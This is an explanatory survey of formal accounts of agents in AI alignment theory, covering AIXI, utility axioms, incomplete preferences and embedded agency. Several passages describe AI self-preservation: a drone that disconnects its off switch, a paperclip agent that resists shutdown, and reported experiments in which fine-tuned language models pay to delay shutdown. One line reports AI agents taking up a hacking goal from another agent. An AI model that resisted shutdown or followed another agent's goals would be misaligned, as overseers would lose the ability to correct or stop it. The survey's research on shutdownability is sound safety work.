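# Formal accounts of agents and their values in AI alignment theory

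## What a formal account of an agent has to specify

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that acts on human values. Some theorists in the field try to define mathematically what an agent is, what it means for an agent to value something, and what a machine would have to compute to act on human values reliably. In this literature, an agent is a system that an observer describes as choosing actions, based on what it observes, to pursue a goal. That description fits a chess engine well and a thermostat only barely. Much of the work is replacing the words "choosing", "observes" and "goal" with objects that theorists can use in calculations.

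The formal accounts fall into three families. Decision-theoretic accounts concern which action is best for a single agent in an uncertain world, given its beliefs and preferences. Game-theoretic accounts cover several agents in one world, such as a machine and the human it serves, or two programs that can read each other's code, where the best action for each depends on what the others do. Topological accounts deal with spaces of agents or of preferences, including which maps between such spaces are continuous and which points those maps leave fixed. Most of this work either builds on one standard model or reacts against it.

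### A drone in a world it cannot fully see

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians, describes it in discrete time steps. At step $t$, the world is in a state $z_t$, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation $x_t$, a noisy and incomplete function of that state, and chooses an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state, which depends on the current state, the action and chance. The process is called "Markov" because earlier states and actions have no further influence on the new state.

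Take a drone that delivers parcels and has an off switch, which its operator holds.

| Part of the model | Symbol | In the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | $z$ | Where the drone really is, what lies beneath it, whether the operator has pressed the switch |
| Observation | $x$ | A camera image, a satellite position fix, the signal from the switch |
| Action | $a$ | Fly on, drop the parcel, turn back, disconnect the receiver for the switch |
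| History | $h$ | Everything the drone has observed and done since take-off |
| Policy | $\pi$ | A rule, possibly random, from each history to the next action |
| World-model | $(p, T)$ | The map and the camera's behaviour over each kind of ground ($p$); how actions change the state ($T$) |
| Belief | $q$ | Probabilities for the hidden states, given the history |
| Utility function | $u$ | A number for each complete flight $\tau$ |

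The belief changes in two moves. The agent first uses $T$ to predict where its last action has taken the world, then uses Bayes's rule to take account of what it observes:

$$\bar q_t(z)=\sum_{z'}T(z\mid z',a_{t-1})\,q_{t-1}(z'),\qquad q_t(z)\propto p(x_t\mid z)\,\bar q_t(z).$$

An ideal agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, where the expectation runs over the flights that its own world-model predicts.

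Suppose the drone assigns probability 0.95 to being over the customer's yard and 0.05 to being over a road. A drop has a utility of 10 in the yard and −100 on the road, and turning back has a utility of 0. Dropping at once has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the drone drops. Now suppose the camera first shows flat grey, which it does 20% of the time over yards and 90% of the time over roads. The probability of the yard falls to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.045), or about 0.81. The expected utility of dropping is now about −11, so the drone should turn back.

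Levine uses a pizza drone to separate two ways a machine can be unsafe. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on $u$. But a drone with a friendly goal will still set the pizza down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the delivery point, and that fault lies in $(p,T)$. More observation does not always correct a bad map. If the world-model gives the highway a probability of zero, no camera image can raise it, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability, and any multiple of zero is zero.

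The off switch exposes a fault in $u$ that is easier to miss: $u$ counts only deliveries and accidents. Before the grey image, a drop was worth 4.5. If at that point the operator has a 0.1 probability of pressing the switch before the parcel leaves, for reasons unrelated to the ground below, the drone's expected utility with the receiver connected is 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. If disconnecting the receiver carries no penalty, doing so raises the expected utility to the full 4.5. A drone that maximizes expected utility will therefore disconnect it, though nobody designed the drone to be hostile to the operator. Staying connected can have the higher expected utility if the operator presses the switch because of something the operator knows and the drone does not, which is the case that assistance games address.

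The model also assumes a clear boundary between the drone and the world, crossed only by actions and observations. Work on embedded agency drops that assumption. The model further assumes that somebody has supplied the world-model.

### AIXI, the reference ideal

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a definition of what an agent should do when nobody can supply one. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, has the agent consider every program $q$ that could be producing its observations. It discards the programs that contradict its history and gives each survivor the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A program one bit shorter therefore counts twice as much, which turns Occam's razor into arithmetic (the idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction). Goals enter as a reward, a number that arrives with each observation. In cycle $k$ the agent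 takes the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\ \max_{\pi}\sum_{q\ \text{fits}\ h}2^{-\ell(q)}\,V(\pi,q),$$

where $V(\pi,q)$ is the total future reward when policy $\pi$ meets environment $q$, and $\pi$ ranges over the policies that agree with the past and take action $a$ now.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. In any single environment, another agent may do better. Hutter gives an example of why no stronger guarantee is possible. There are two possible worlds, and the agent starts by choosing between two actions. In one world, one action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In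 the other world, the outcomes are swapped. The agent can't observe anything beforehand that tells the worlds apart, so no policy is safe in both.

AIXI is uncomputable, so no one can run it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter's retrospective, describes it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Hutter constructed a bounded version that outperforms every agent limited to programs of length $l$ and running time $t$, but its computing time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$. When $l$ is only 100 bits, $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$.

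### Where the ideal falls short

Vanessa Kosoy runs a small research group, CORAL, that is trying to build a mathematical theory of agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from AIXI and lists five problems that such a theory has to solve.

*Bounded computation.* Capping the running time of the programs in AIXI's prior makes the agent computable but typically leaves it intractable. Efficient learning algorithms exist for small decision processes in which every mistake is reversible, but the real world is large and some mistakes in it are irreversible. When irreversible steps are possible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible in the worst case), even when the agent considers only a handful of simple hypotheses. Alignment needs a tractable account of agents in such settings because a guarantee about an agent that nobody can run does not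 carry over to the agents that people do run.

A formal account should specify what it guarantees in the particular world the agent inhabits, since good average performance over all computable worlds doesn't ensure good performance in that one. Kosoy wants a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its actual world. No such bound can hold across all computable worlds, because some contain traps, such as Hutter's heaven and hell. Even without traps, learning can be slow. A terminal that gives reward only for the right $n$-bit password takes about $n$ bits to describe, but opening it takes on the order of $2^n$ attempts. The prior can also prevent learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) revisits the "dogmatic prior", a strong initial belief that any departure from some arbitrary policy brings zero reward forever. An AIXI with that prior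 has every reason not to test that belief. Designers who expect a machine to learn human values need to know that it will learn them in the actual world, and within a practical time.

A formal account of an agent has to allow for values over things the agent does not observe. AIXI's reward is part of its input, but people care about things they never see, such as how many people suffer from malaria. Similarly, the drone's customer cares whether the parcel is in the yard, whatever the camera shows. One can replace such a value with its expected value given the observations, but this averages over many possible worlds, and a guarantee about the average need not hold in the actual one. It also leaves two agents with different sensors no shared set of outcomes over which to compare their preferences, and without that comparison "aligned with a human" has no exact meaning. *Value Under Ignorance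 in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly addresses this by extending AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function and proving that an optimal policy exists. However, the utility still depends only on the history of actions and observations, so it cannot directly represent a preference about the parcel itself.

*The agent's privileged viewpoint.* AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of a program that computes the agent's observations from its actions. Physicists instead judge the simplicity of a theory by its equations for particles or fields. Kosoy notes that equations for the colours at each point on somebody's retina would be horrifically complicated. A machine that measures simplicity in terms of its own sensor data may settle on strange hypotheses about what produces the data, and a designer who wants it to act on facts about people has to rule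 those hypotheses out. AIXI also cannot include itself among its hypotheses, because they are all computable and it is not. Genewein and colleagues credit recent work with extending the theory to agents inside their environment.

A formal account also has to cover agents that are not ideal. AIXI specifies what a perfect agent would do given a utility function, but alignment theorists need to determine which systems in the world are agents and what goals they have. They need this because humans are the non-ideal agents whose values a machine has to learn, and because training may produce agents that nobody intended. Optimality for some utility function is too weak a test, because any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. A drone that falls out of the sky would count as an optimal agent whose goal is to fall. Measures of agency are attempts to supply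 a better way to identify agents and their goals.

### What a proof would buy

In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo observes that informal questions, such as whether wanting things leads to seeking power by default or whether that is a human quirk, let everybody take part but are too imprecise to be tractable. Kosoy's main argument for mathematics is that inside a precise model one can prove that a design is aligned, or at least conjecture it on strong grounds, which leaves only the model's assumptions in doubt. Without such a model, the case for a design is a chain of plausible steps, any of which may be wrong or may hide an unstated assumption. Somebody still has to check the model's assumptions against the real system, which may take physics or cognitive science. Similarly, in cryptography, a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. In *Mathematical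 theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for CORAL, Kosoy describes the aim as proving that alignment protocols work "under clear, well-defined assumptions".

A formal account of an agent should produce an operational specification, which states precisely what a design or measurement takes as input, what it computes, and under which assumptions its guarantee holds. "The drone shall deliver safely" is too vague to qualify because it states none of these. A sufficiently precise specification could say that the drone uses the map, the position fix and the camera image to compute the probability that the customer's yard is below, and drops the parcel only if that probability is at least 0.99. If the world-model is accurate, then on average at most one drop in a hundred lands elsewhere. If parcels land on roads more often than that, an engineer knows to check the world-model or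 the code that computes the probability.

Levine divides the production of an AI system into five stages (define, measure, train, test, deploy) and shows how a failure in deployment can originate in the definition. In Levine's example, a tool for proving inequalities returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The flaw is in the definition, so more testing against the same definition would not have found it.

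Kosoy also makes the bolder claim that every unanswered basic question about agency is a danger. Either an AI lacks the poorly understood ability, in which case it is probably too weak to protect humanity, or it has the ability and nobody knows why, in which case it is probably misaligned, since alignment is a small target. This argument seems too quick, because people ran steam engines for generations before thermodynamics explained them. Kosoy also uses the engine comparison, arguing that an engineer who has the concepts of heat and work reasons better even without calculating. Genewein and colleagues use it more cautiously. They point out that knowing thermodynamics is not enough to build a combustion engine, and that theory like AIXI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. The main question is how far test results generalize. Kosoy holds that without a theory nobody can be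 confident that they extend to new scales, architectures and situations, and alignment researchers worry about systems that behave well only until they become powerful.

### Neither quite mathematics nor quite science

*Agent foundations* (2025), by Alex Altair, who works in the field, describes the difficulty that critics of the method raise. Scientists, Altair writes, look for theories that fit observations, while mathematicians derive theorems that need not describe anything. Agent foundations, the usual name for this research, studies something in the real world by almost purely mathematical means, and its researchers are not yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair sees no use for experiments in this work, because powerful agents do not exist yet, building one to study it would be reckless, and current models do not display the phenomenon. Altair's precedent is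 computability theory, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 without meeting problems that only an experiment could settle.

In reply to the post, an anonymous commenter argued that someone who cannot think of a relevant experiment cannot find out that a theory is unsuited to its purpose. The commenter added that pure mathematics looks surprisingly useful because people remember the useful parts, and that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalizes cleanly. The commenter also argued that humans and present-day AI models are both agents of a sort, so a theory that doesn't help explain either is unlikely to fit the first powerful AI. Another commenter, aysja, replied with a list of ideas that began in thought, including Einstein's on simultaneity and Turing's machines, and added that most experiments are discarded too. The first commenter answered that such ideas lasted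 because experimenters then checked and corrected them.

The sceptic is right on one point. An experiment can show that a definition of "agent" or "goal" picks out the wrong things, even though it cannot refute a theorem, and Altair admits to being unsure which definitions to choose. A recent event also counts against the claim about current models. Levine recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. They got this goal from another AI agent, not from a human. A theory of goals ought to help explain such cases. Levine's own open problems tend in this direction. One is how many experiments it takes to recover an agent's world-model from its behaviour.

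Another doubt is whether this research will solve alignment in time. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long promoted it, but in 2024 made public communication and policy its top priority, having grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment soon enough. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution and much less sure that it will arrive in time. Readers who later reviewed *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disagreed about how automated research affects the agenda's value. One thought the approach was underrated, because large numbers of automated researchers will need well-posed problems to work on. Another thought safety work in the AIXI setting was overrated compared with plans that rely on the automation itself. The first reviewer's argument has since grown stronger. Genewein and colleagues cite a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical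 manuscripts, many with machine-checkable proofs. Proofs may soon be easy to produce, but a proof checker cannot be used to judge whether the definition of an agent they start from is a good one.

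## Representing what an agent wants: utilities, incomplete preferences and goal distributions

In the standard model, the drone is given a utility function: 10 for a parcel in the yard, −100 for a parcel on the road, and 0 for turning back. Nobody finds such a list inside a person or most machines, but an observer can hope to learn which options an agent prefers. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented by a utility function. Alignment theorists disagree about whether advanced AI will meet those conditions and whether people do.

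### Four axioms

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Dropping a parcel over uncertain ground is a lottery between the yard and the road. Levine states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes $\Omega$ and four axioms:

- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $M$ at least as much as $N$, it likes $L$ at least as much as $N$.
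- *Continuity.* Tiny changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$L\succeq M\iff\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\ \ge\ \sum_{\omega\in\Omega}M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

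where $L\succeq M$ means that the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$. The function is unique except that one may replace $u$ by $au+b$ with $a>0$.

The drone's −100 therefore reflects where the drone switches from one choice to another, not an amount of harm. The drone is indifferent between dropping and turning back when the probability $p$ of the yard satisfies $10p-100(1-p)=0$, which gives $p\approx0.91$. A drone with utilities of 1, −10 and 0 would switch at the same point. If the original drone rated the road at −1000 instead, it would drop only when $p$ was above about 0.99.

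### From exploitable to coherent

The usual reason to expect capable agents to obey the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. It starts with A and \$100. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts each time and ends up with A again, but only \$97. After 33 rounds it has a dollar left. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), such an argument must show that an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

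The conclusion that capable agents maximize expected utility requires three further premises: that violating any axiom exposes an agent to a money pump, that capable agents will not stay exposed, and that only obeying the axioms protects them.

The second premise is plausible but limited. Levine suggests that competition may select against exploitable agents, and notes that reinforcement learning already trains agents on a numerical reward. But an exploitable agent loses nothing unless it meets a trader who knows its preferences and can offer the right trades in the right order.

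The first premise is weaker than it looks, because the dollar pump rules out only cyclic preferences, and transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, violates transitivity and can still decline the first trade without acting against any preference. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions about the world, some of which may be false. The utility theorem needs no such assumptions. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post on Gustafsson's book, points out that the pumps for transitivity and independence presuppose completeness, so rejecting completeness also weakens the case for the other axioms.

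The third premise also fails on completeness. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either. No utility function fits these preferences, because anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, which would make those two equal. Decision theorists call this kind of missing preference a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option does not make that option preferred.

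This agent can also be money-pumped. Suppose it holds a pepperoni pizza, which is worth a dollar more to it than mushroom. It could swap the pepperoni for anchovy, then the anchovy for mushroom, and lose a dollar. It has no reason to refuse either trade, but no reason to accept either one. It can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up pepperoni, it would then keep the anchovy, without ever having acted against a preference. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal rule of this sort, in which the agent chooses among whole plans, and derives conditions under which it neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains.

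One commenter on Petersen's post objects that the rule merely moves "trammelling" to the first moment. Trammelling is the process by which an agent's past choices close its preferential gaps, until it behaves like an agent with complete preferences. Another critic, replying to *There are no coherence theorems*, finds completeness quite reasonable and asks for one concrete case of a highly intelligent, economically useful system without it. The request is fair, but in making it the critic concedes that the money pump alone does not settle the matter.

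In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy treats coherence theorems as evidence for expected utility, and argues that objections to single axioms miss the point because nobody should expect a watertight proof. Kosoy finds stronger evidence in the body of theory that expected utility supports, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to use utility functions in models, but a weaker reason to predict that a particular trained system will have one.

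### Using a preferential gap as an off switch

The most developed use of incomplete preferences is Thornley's answer to the shutdown problem, the problem of how to build a capable agent that lets people turn it off. Thornley first proved a theorem about why this is hard, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticizes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. It assumes that the agent's preferences obey conditions much like the four axioms and that the agent does not care about tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will press the button whenever it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed. Whenever it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, it will try to prevent the pressing, as the drone does when it disconnects its receiver.

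Thorstad doubts that this makes shutdown hard in practice. A dog that would rather eat what is in its mouth still drops it when its owner asks, and an AI's preferences might depend on requests in the same way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a related approach, modeling shutdown as a special case of an assistance game. But designers who rely on such deference must first instill it, and in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) wants a fallback in case they fail.

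If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between a short life and a long one, any slight improvement to either will create one. For example, if the agent wants paperclips, adding one paperclip to the long life makes it prefer the long life. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two lives, it still lacks a preference however many paperclips are added. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. "Preference" here is shorthand for behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

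Thornley argues that such an agent need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent out in the world never gets to choose a length outright. Whatever it does, there is some probability of an early shutdown and some of a late one, so resisting and allowing shutdown are both lotteries over the same lengths. Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference among several outcomes will not give up anything to shift probability between them. If a wheel decides which free ice cream you get, and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the vendor a dollar to bias the wheel. Together with an extension of POST to lotteries, this condition implies what Thornley calls Neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another at every possible length, and better at some length, the agent takes it, however the two options spread probability over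 the lengths.

In Thornley's example, a paperclip-maker that resists shutdown makes one fewer paperclip at the first step but raises its chance of reaching a second step from 0.1 to 0.9.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

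An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip rather than 0 in one case and 3 rather than 2 in the other. The designers have not had to correct the neutral agent's goal, which is still to make paperclips.

Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for tax evasion: you will be richer if you do not pay, whether or not you go to jail, so you should not pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a parallel case and replies that the evader goes wrong because they prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference between a short life with one paperclip and a long life with two. This reply seems right as a defence of the agent's consistency.

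It does not answer Thorstad's complaint about the losses Neutrality can cause. Sometimes people want a machine to keep running, and a neutral agent will not give up anything to do so. If the table counted money in the user's account instead of paperclips, the user would be 0.6 worse off in expectation, and other examples can make the loss arbitrarily large. The agent's refusal makes it safe but also less useful, because Neutrality applies whether the user would welcome the extension or forbid it.

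Neutrality also leaves open what the agent does when resisting shutdown requires no sacrifice at any trajectory length. Nor does it stop the agent from creating other agents if that looks worthwhile at every length, though Thornley and collaborators expect copies to inherit the neutrality and expect the agent not to sacrifice anything to hide them.

### Training it in

To instil POST, the researchers lower the reward for repeating a length. The agent plays a series of rounds in environments that look the same to it, and cannot see or remember which lengths it chose before. In round $i$ it receives

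$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $c$ is its score, $m$ the best possible score for the length it chose, $k$ the number of available lengths, $n$ the number of times it has already chosen this one, and $\lambda$ a constant between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0.9$ and two lengths, repeating the first round's length in the second round multiplies the reward by 0.95, and switching multiplies it by 1.05. An agent that can't remember its last choice can't alternate on purpose, so the best it can do is randomize. The name of the method is DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories".

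Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on very simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and language models. Their grid agents could press a button that delayed shutdown. They used entropy to measure how randomly the agents chose between lengths, with 1 meaning an even split between two lengths. On new grids, DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 under two training algorithms, while conventionally trained agents scored 0. The researchers were surprised that the DReST agents also collected a larger fraction of the coins available for the length they chose (0.74, against 0.67 and 0.64 for conventionally trained agents), perhaps because randomness reduced overfitting.

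The language-model results have a less tidy history. In October 2026 the researchers found that the order of the options had partly driven their earlier figures, and they reran the experiments with four larger models. They trained each model on prompts that offered a short or a long run and better or worse work, then tested it on a different kind of choice. In one test prompt, a model summarizing a legal case has a 35% chance of a late shutdown. It can raise that to 75% by writing a script, at a cost of two points of quality whenever shutdown comes. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, and a neutral agent declines. The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports how often each model paid to influence its shutdown, in the main test and in a follow-up where the expected gain was smaller:

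| Model | Main test, ordinary fine-tuning | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary fine-tuning | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The effect does not look like mere noise. Two of the models fell below 50% in the follow-up, which added randomness alone could not cause, and all four still took the action almost every time when it improved the work. But in the main test, every DReST model made a sacrifice to influence its shutdown at least about two-thirds of the time. On prompts like those in training, the same models randomized well, scoring 0.65 to 0.88, where fair coin tosses would average about 0.90. So they had mostly learned POST, at least for simple choices, without becoming neutral. If Thornley's proof is sound, they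 must violate one of its other conditions, probably the one against making sacrifices to influence shutdown. Thornley expects competent agents to meet that condition by default.

### A goal as a prediction

Active inference, an approach from theoretical neuroscience, represents a goal as a probability distribution $g$ over observations instead of a utility function. It treats an agent as a predictor that acts to make certain predictions come true, and $g$ is high for the observations the agent is meant to bring about. In Levine's example, $g$ is much higher for a normal body temperature than for a low one, so a creature that gets cold is surprised and reaches for a coat.

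"Surprise" has an exact meaning here: the surprise of an observation $x$, measured against the goal, is $-\log g(x)$. As Levine presents it, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy,

$$\mathcal F(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb E_\pi\big[-\log g(x_t)\big]-\sum_t I_\pi(z_t;x_t).$$

The first sum is the agent's expected surprise. In the second, $I_\pi(z_t;x_t)$ is the mutual information between the hidden state and the coming observation, which is how much the agent expects to learn about the world from that observation.

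If we set $u(\tau)=\sum_t\log g(x_t)$ for a whole flight $\tau$, the first sum equals $-\mathbb E_\pi[u(\tau)]$, so minimizing it without the second sum is the same as maximizing expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility $u$ on a finite set of observations becomes a goal distribution if we take $g(x)$ proportional to $e^{u(x)}$, since the normalizing constant only shifts $u$ by a constant.

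The information term can change the decision. Suppose a drone in a cloud assigns equal probability to a yard and a road below. If it hovers, its camera shows grey. If it descends, the camera shows whether the yard or the road is there. Let $g$ be 0.6 for an image of the yard, 0.3 for grey and 0.1 for an image of the road. With natural logarithms, the expected surprise is 1.20 for hovering and 1.41 for descending, so a drone that looked one step ahead and maximized $\log g$ would hover. But descending also provides $\log 2\approx0.69$ of information, while hovering provides none. Subtracting the information from the expected surprise gives free energies of 0.71 for descending and 1.20 for hovering, so the active predictor descends.

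An ordinary utility maximizer would also descend if it planned far enough ahead to see what it could do with the image. Valuing information directly takes less computation than that planning, but it can also lead an agent to give up utility for information it has no use for. The trade-off depends on the scale of $u$, which the utility theorem does not fix. If $u$ is multiplied by four, the difference in surprise, 0.81, outweighs the information, so the drone stays in the cloud.

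The cloud also illustrates the best-known objection to the approach. If agents minimize surprise, they should find the most predictable place they can, such as a dark, quiet room, and stay there. An agent that measured surprise against its own predictions would hover in the cloud, since it expects to see grey and does. The standard answer is that the agent measures surprise against its goal, so a dark room is surprising if the goal gives little weight to darkness, and that the agent would also learn nothing there. For the drone, the information term alone only produces a tie between hovering and descending, because descending adds 0.69 to both unpredictability and information. The goal distribution breaks the tie in favor of leaving the cloud.

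Beliefs work in a similar way. Exact Bayesian updating requires a sum over every hidden state, which takes too much computation in a large world. The active predictor instead picks, from a family of simple distributions, the one closest to the exact answer, using a measure it can compute without that sum. If the family contains every distribution, this method reproduces Bayes's rule. The active predictor is a more realistic model of a bounded agent than exact expected-utility maximization, but as a way to state human goals it shares the limitation of AIXI's reward, because $g$ covers only what the agent observes.

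### Do language models have utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have preferences coherent enough to count as a utility function. They described many pairs of outcomes to a model and asked which outcome in each pair it preferred. They then fitted a score for each outcome, choosing the scores that made the observed choices as likely as possible. They reported that recent models have broad, coherent value systems, and that more capable models conform more closely to the axioms of utility theory.

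The basic finding has replicated. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies). These utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, and at least 88.9% for every pairing of model and domain. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between risky portfolios, which are closer to the lotteries in the theorem, and found that the choices satisfied transitivity and continuity perfectly or almost perfectly.

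There is also some evidence of a mechanism behind these utilities. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple readout of a network's internal activity, to predict the fitted utilities of two open models. Shifting the activity along the probe's direction changed the models' choices. When the researchers gave a model an evil persona, the probe's readings changed sign. So the utilities seem to belong to the character a model is playing at least as much as to the model itself.

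It is much less clear whether these preferences guide action. In the behavioural experiments that followed the replication, the fitted rankings did not work as incentives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies what models choose to do rather than what they report, cites earlier work that found only moderate coherence in such choices. A utility function that predicts a model's answers to questions about outcomes but not its actions is not yet the kind the coherence argument is about.

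The method also partly assumes completeness, because the model must name one of two outcomes and cannot answer that it has no preference. To find a preferential gap, a researcher would have to look for pairs where the model chooses at random, improve one option slightly, and check whether its choices stay random. High accuracy on held-back pairs shows that a ranking fits the model's choices, which supports transitivity but is a poor test of completeness.

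### Do people?

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, ask why Mazeika's result should surprise anyone, given that developers train models with methods taken from rational choice theory. Their larger criticism is that the same theory has become the field's default account of human values. Of the 94 alignment papers they annotated, 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% use utility maximization in some form.

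The percentages are rough. Annotators agreed on whether a paper defines value in 75% of cases, but agreement was low after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect). The sample is also biased towards the result, since the papers all came from citations of four influential works on training models from human feedback. The figures measure how common the assumption is in that line of research, not whether it is false.

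*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a utility function does not adequately represent what a person wants. Systems that learn from human choices usually assume that a person picks option $c$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[U(c)]}$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. With $\beta=2$ and two options of utility 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 88% of the time. This model treats mistakes as random, but real mistakes are systematic. For example, people overweight losses and choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people's preferences are incomplete because some human values are incommensurable, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and values instead of starting with them. They would rather align an AI with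 the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, than with anyone's utility function.

Kosoy finds the claim that humans have no utility function deeply unconvincing. Kosoy suspects that much of the behavioural research does not replicate, but the main argument is that people recognize irrational behaviour as irrational. Someone who learns of a bias usually tries to correct it, unless it is too minor to bother with. This suggests that the bias comes from limited computation, limited information or noise rather than from what the person wants. The word "alignment" also presupposes that people have values, since a machine can only fail to serve a person's values if the person has some. A theory of alignment therefore needs a model in which people have values.

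This reply works better against biases than against gaps in preferences. People who discover that their preferences run in a circle tend to want to fix them, but people who can't rank a career in music against one in medicine, even when one is offered at a slightly higher salary, don't usually think they have made a mistake. Assuming that people have values also doesn't require assuming that those values fit on a single scale.

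Kosoy reasonably asks anyone who wants to abandon expected utility to offer either a better alternative or a concrete problem that nobody can solve without one. Shutdown is probably the best candidate for such a problem so far, since Thornley's solution depends on preferences that no utility function over whole trajectories can represent. But according to Thornley, agents trained this way have complete preferences once deployed and, under some further conditions, act as expected-utility maximizers that are certain they cannot affect when they will be shut down.

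## The boundary between an agent and its environment

A real drone is part of its environment. Its off switch is wired into it, lightning can scramble its memory, and a technician can replace its program. The standard model and AIXI instead treat the agent as separate from its environment. Theorists call the line between the two the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Some study what goes wrong when a model assumes this boundary, while others try to derive it from something more basic or do without it.

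### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, but nothing in the game can affect him, and he can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she is trying to change, smaller than that world and made of the same material. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but nobody has a comparable theory of agents like Emmy.

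The first difficulty is choosing an action. Alexei can compare the results of different button presses, but Emmy's action is itself a fact about her world, and she may be able to predict it. Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take \$5 or \$10. If it knows from its own code that it will take the \$10, then taking the \$5 has probability zero, and computing the expected value of doing so requires dividing by zero.

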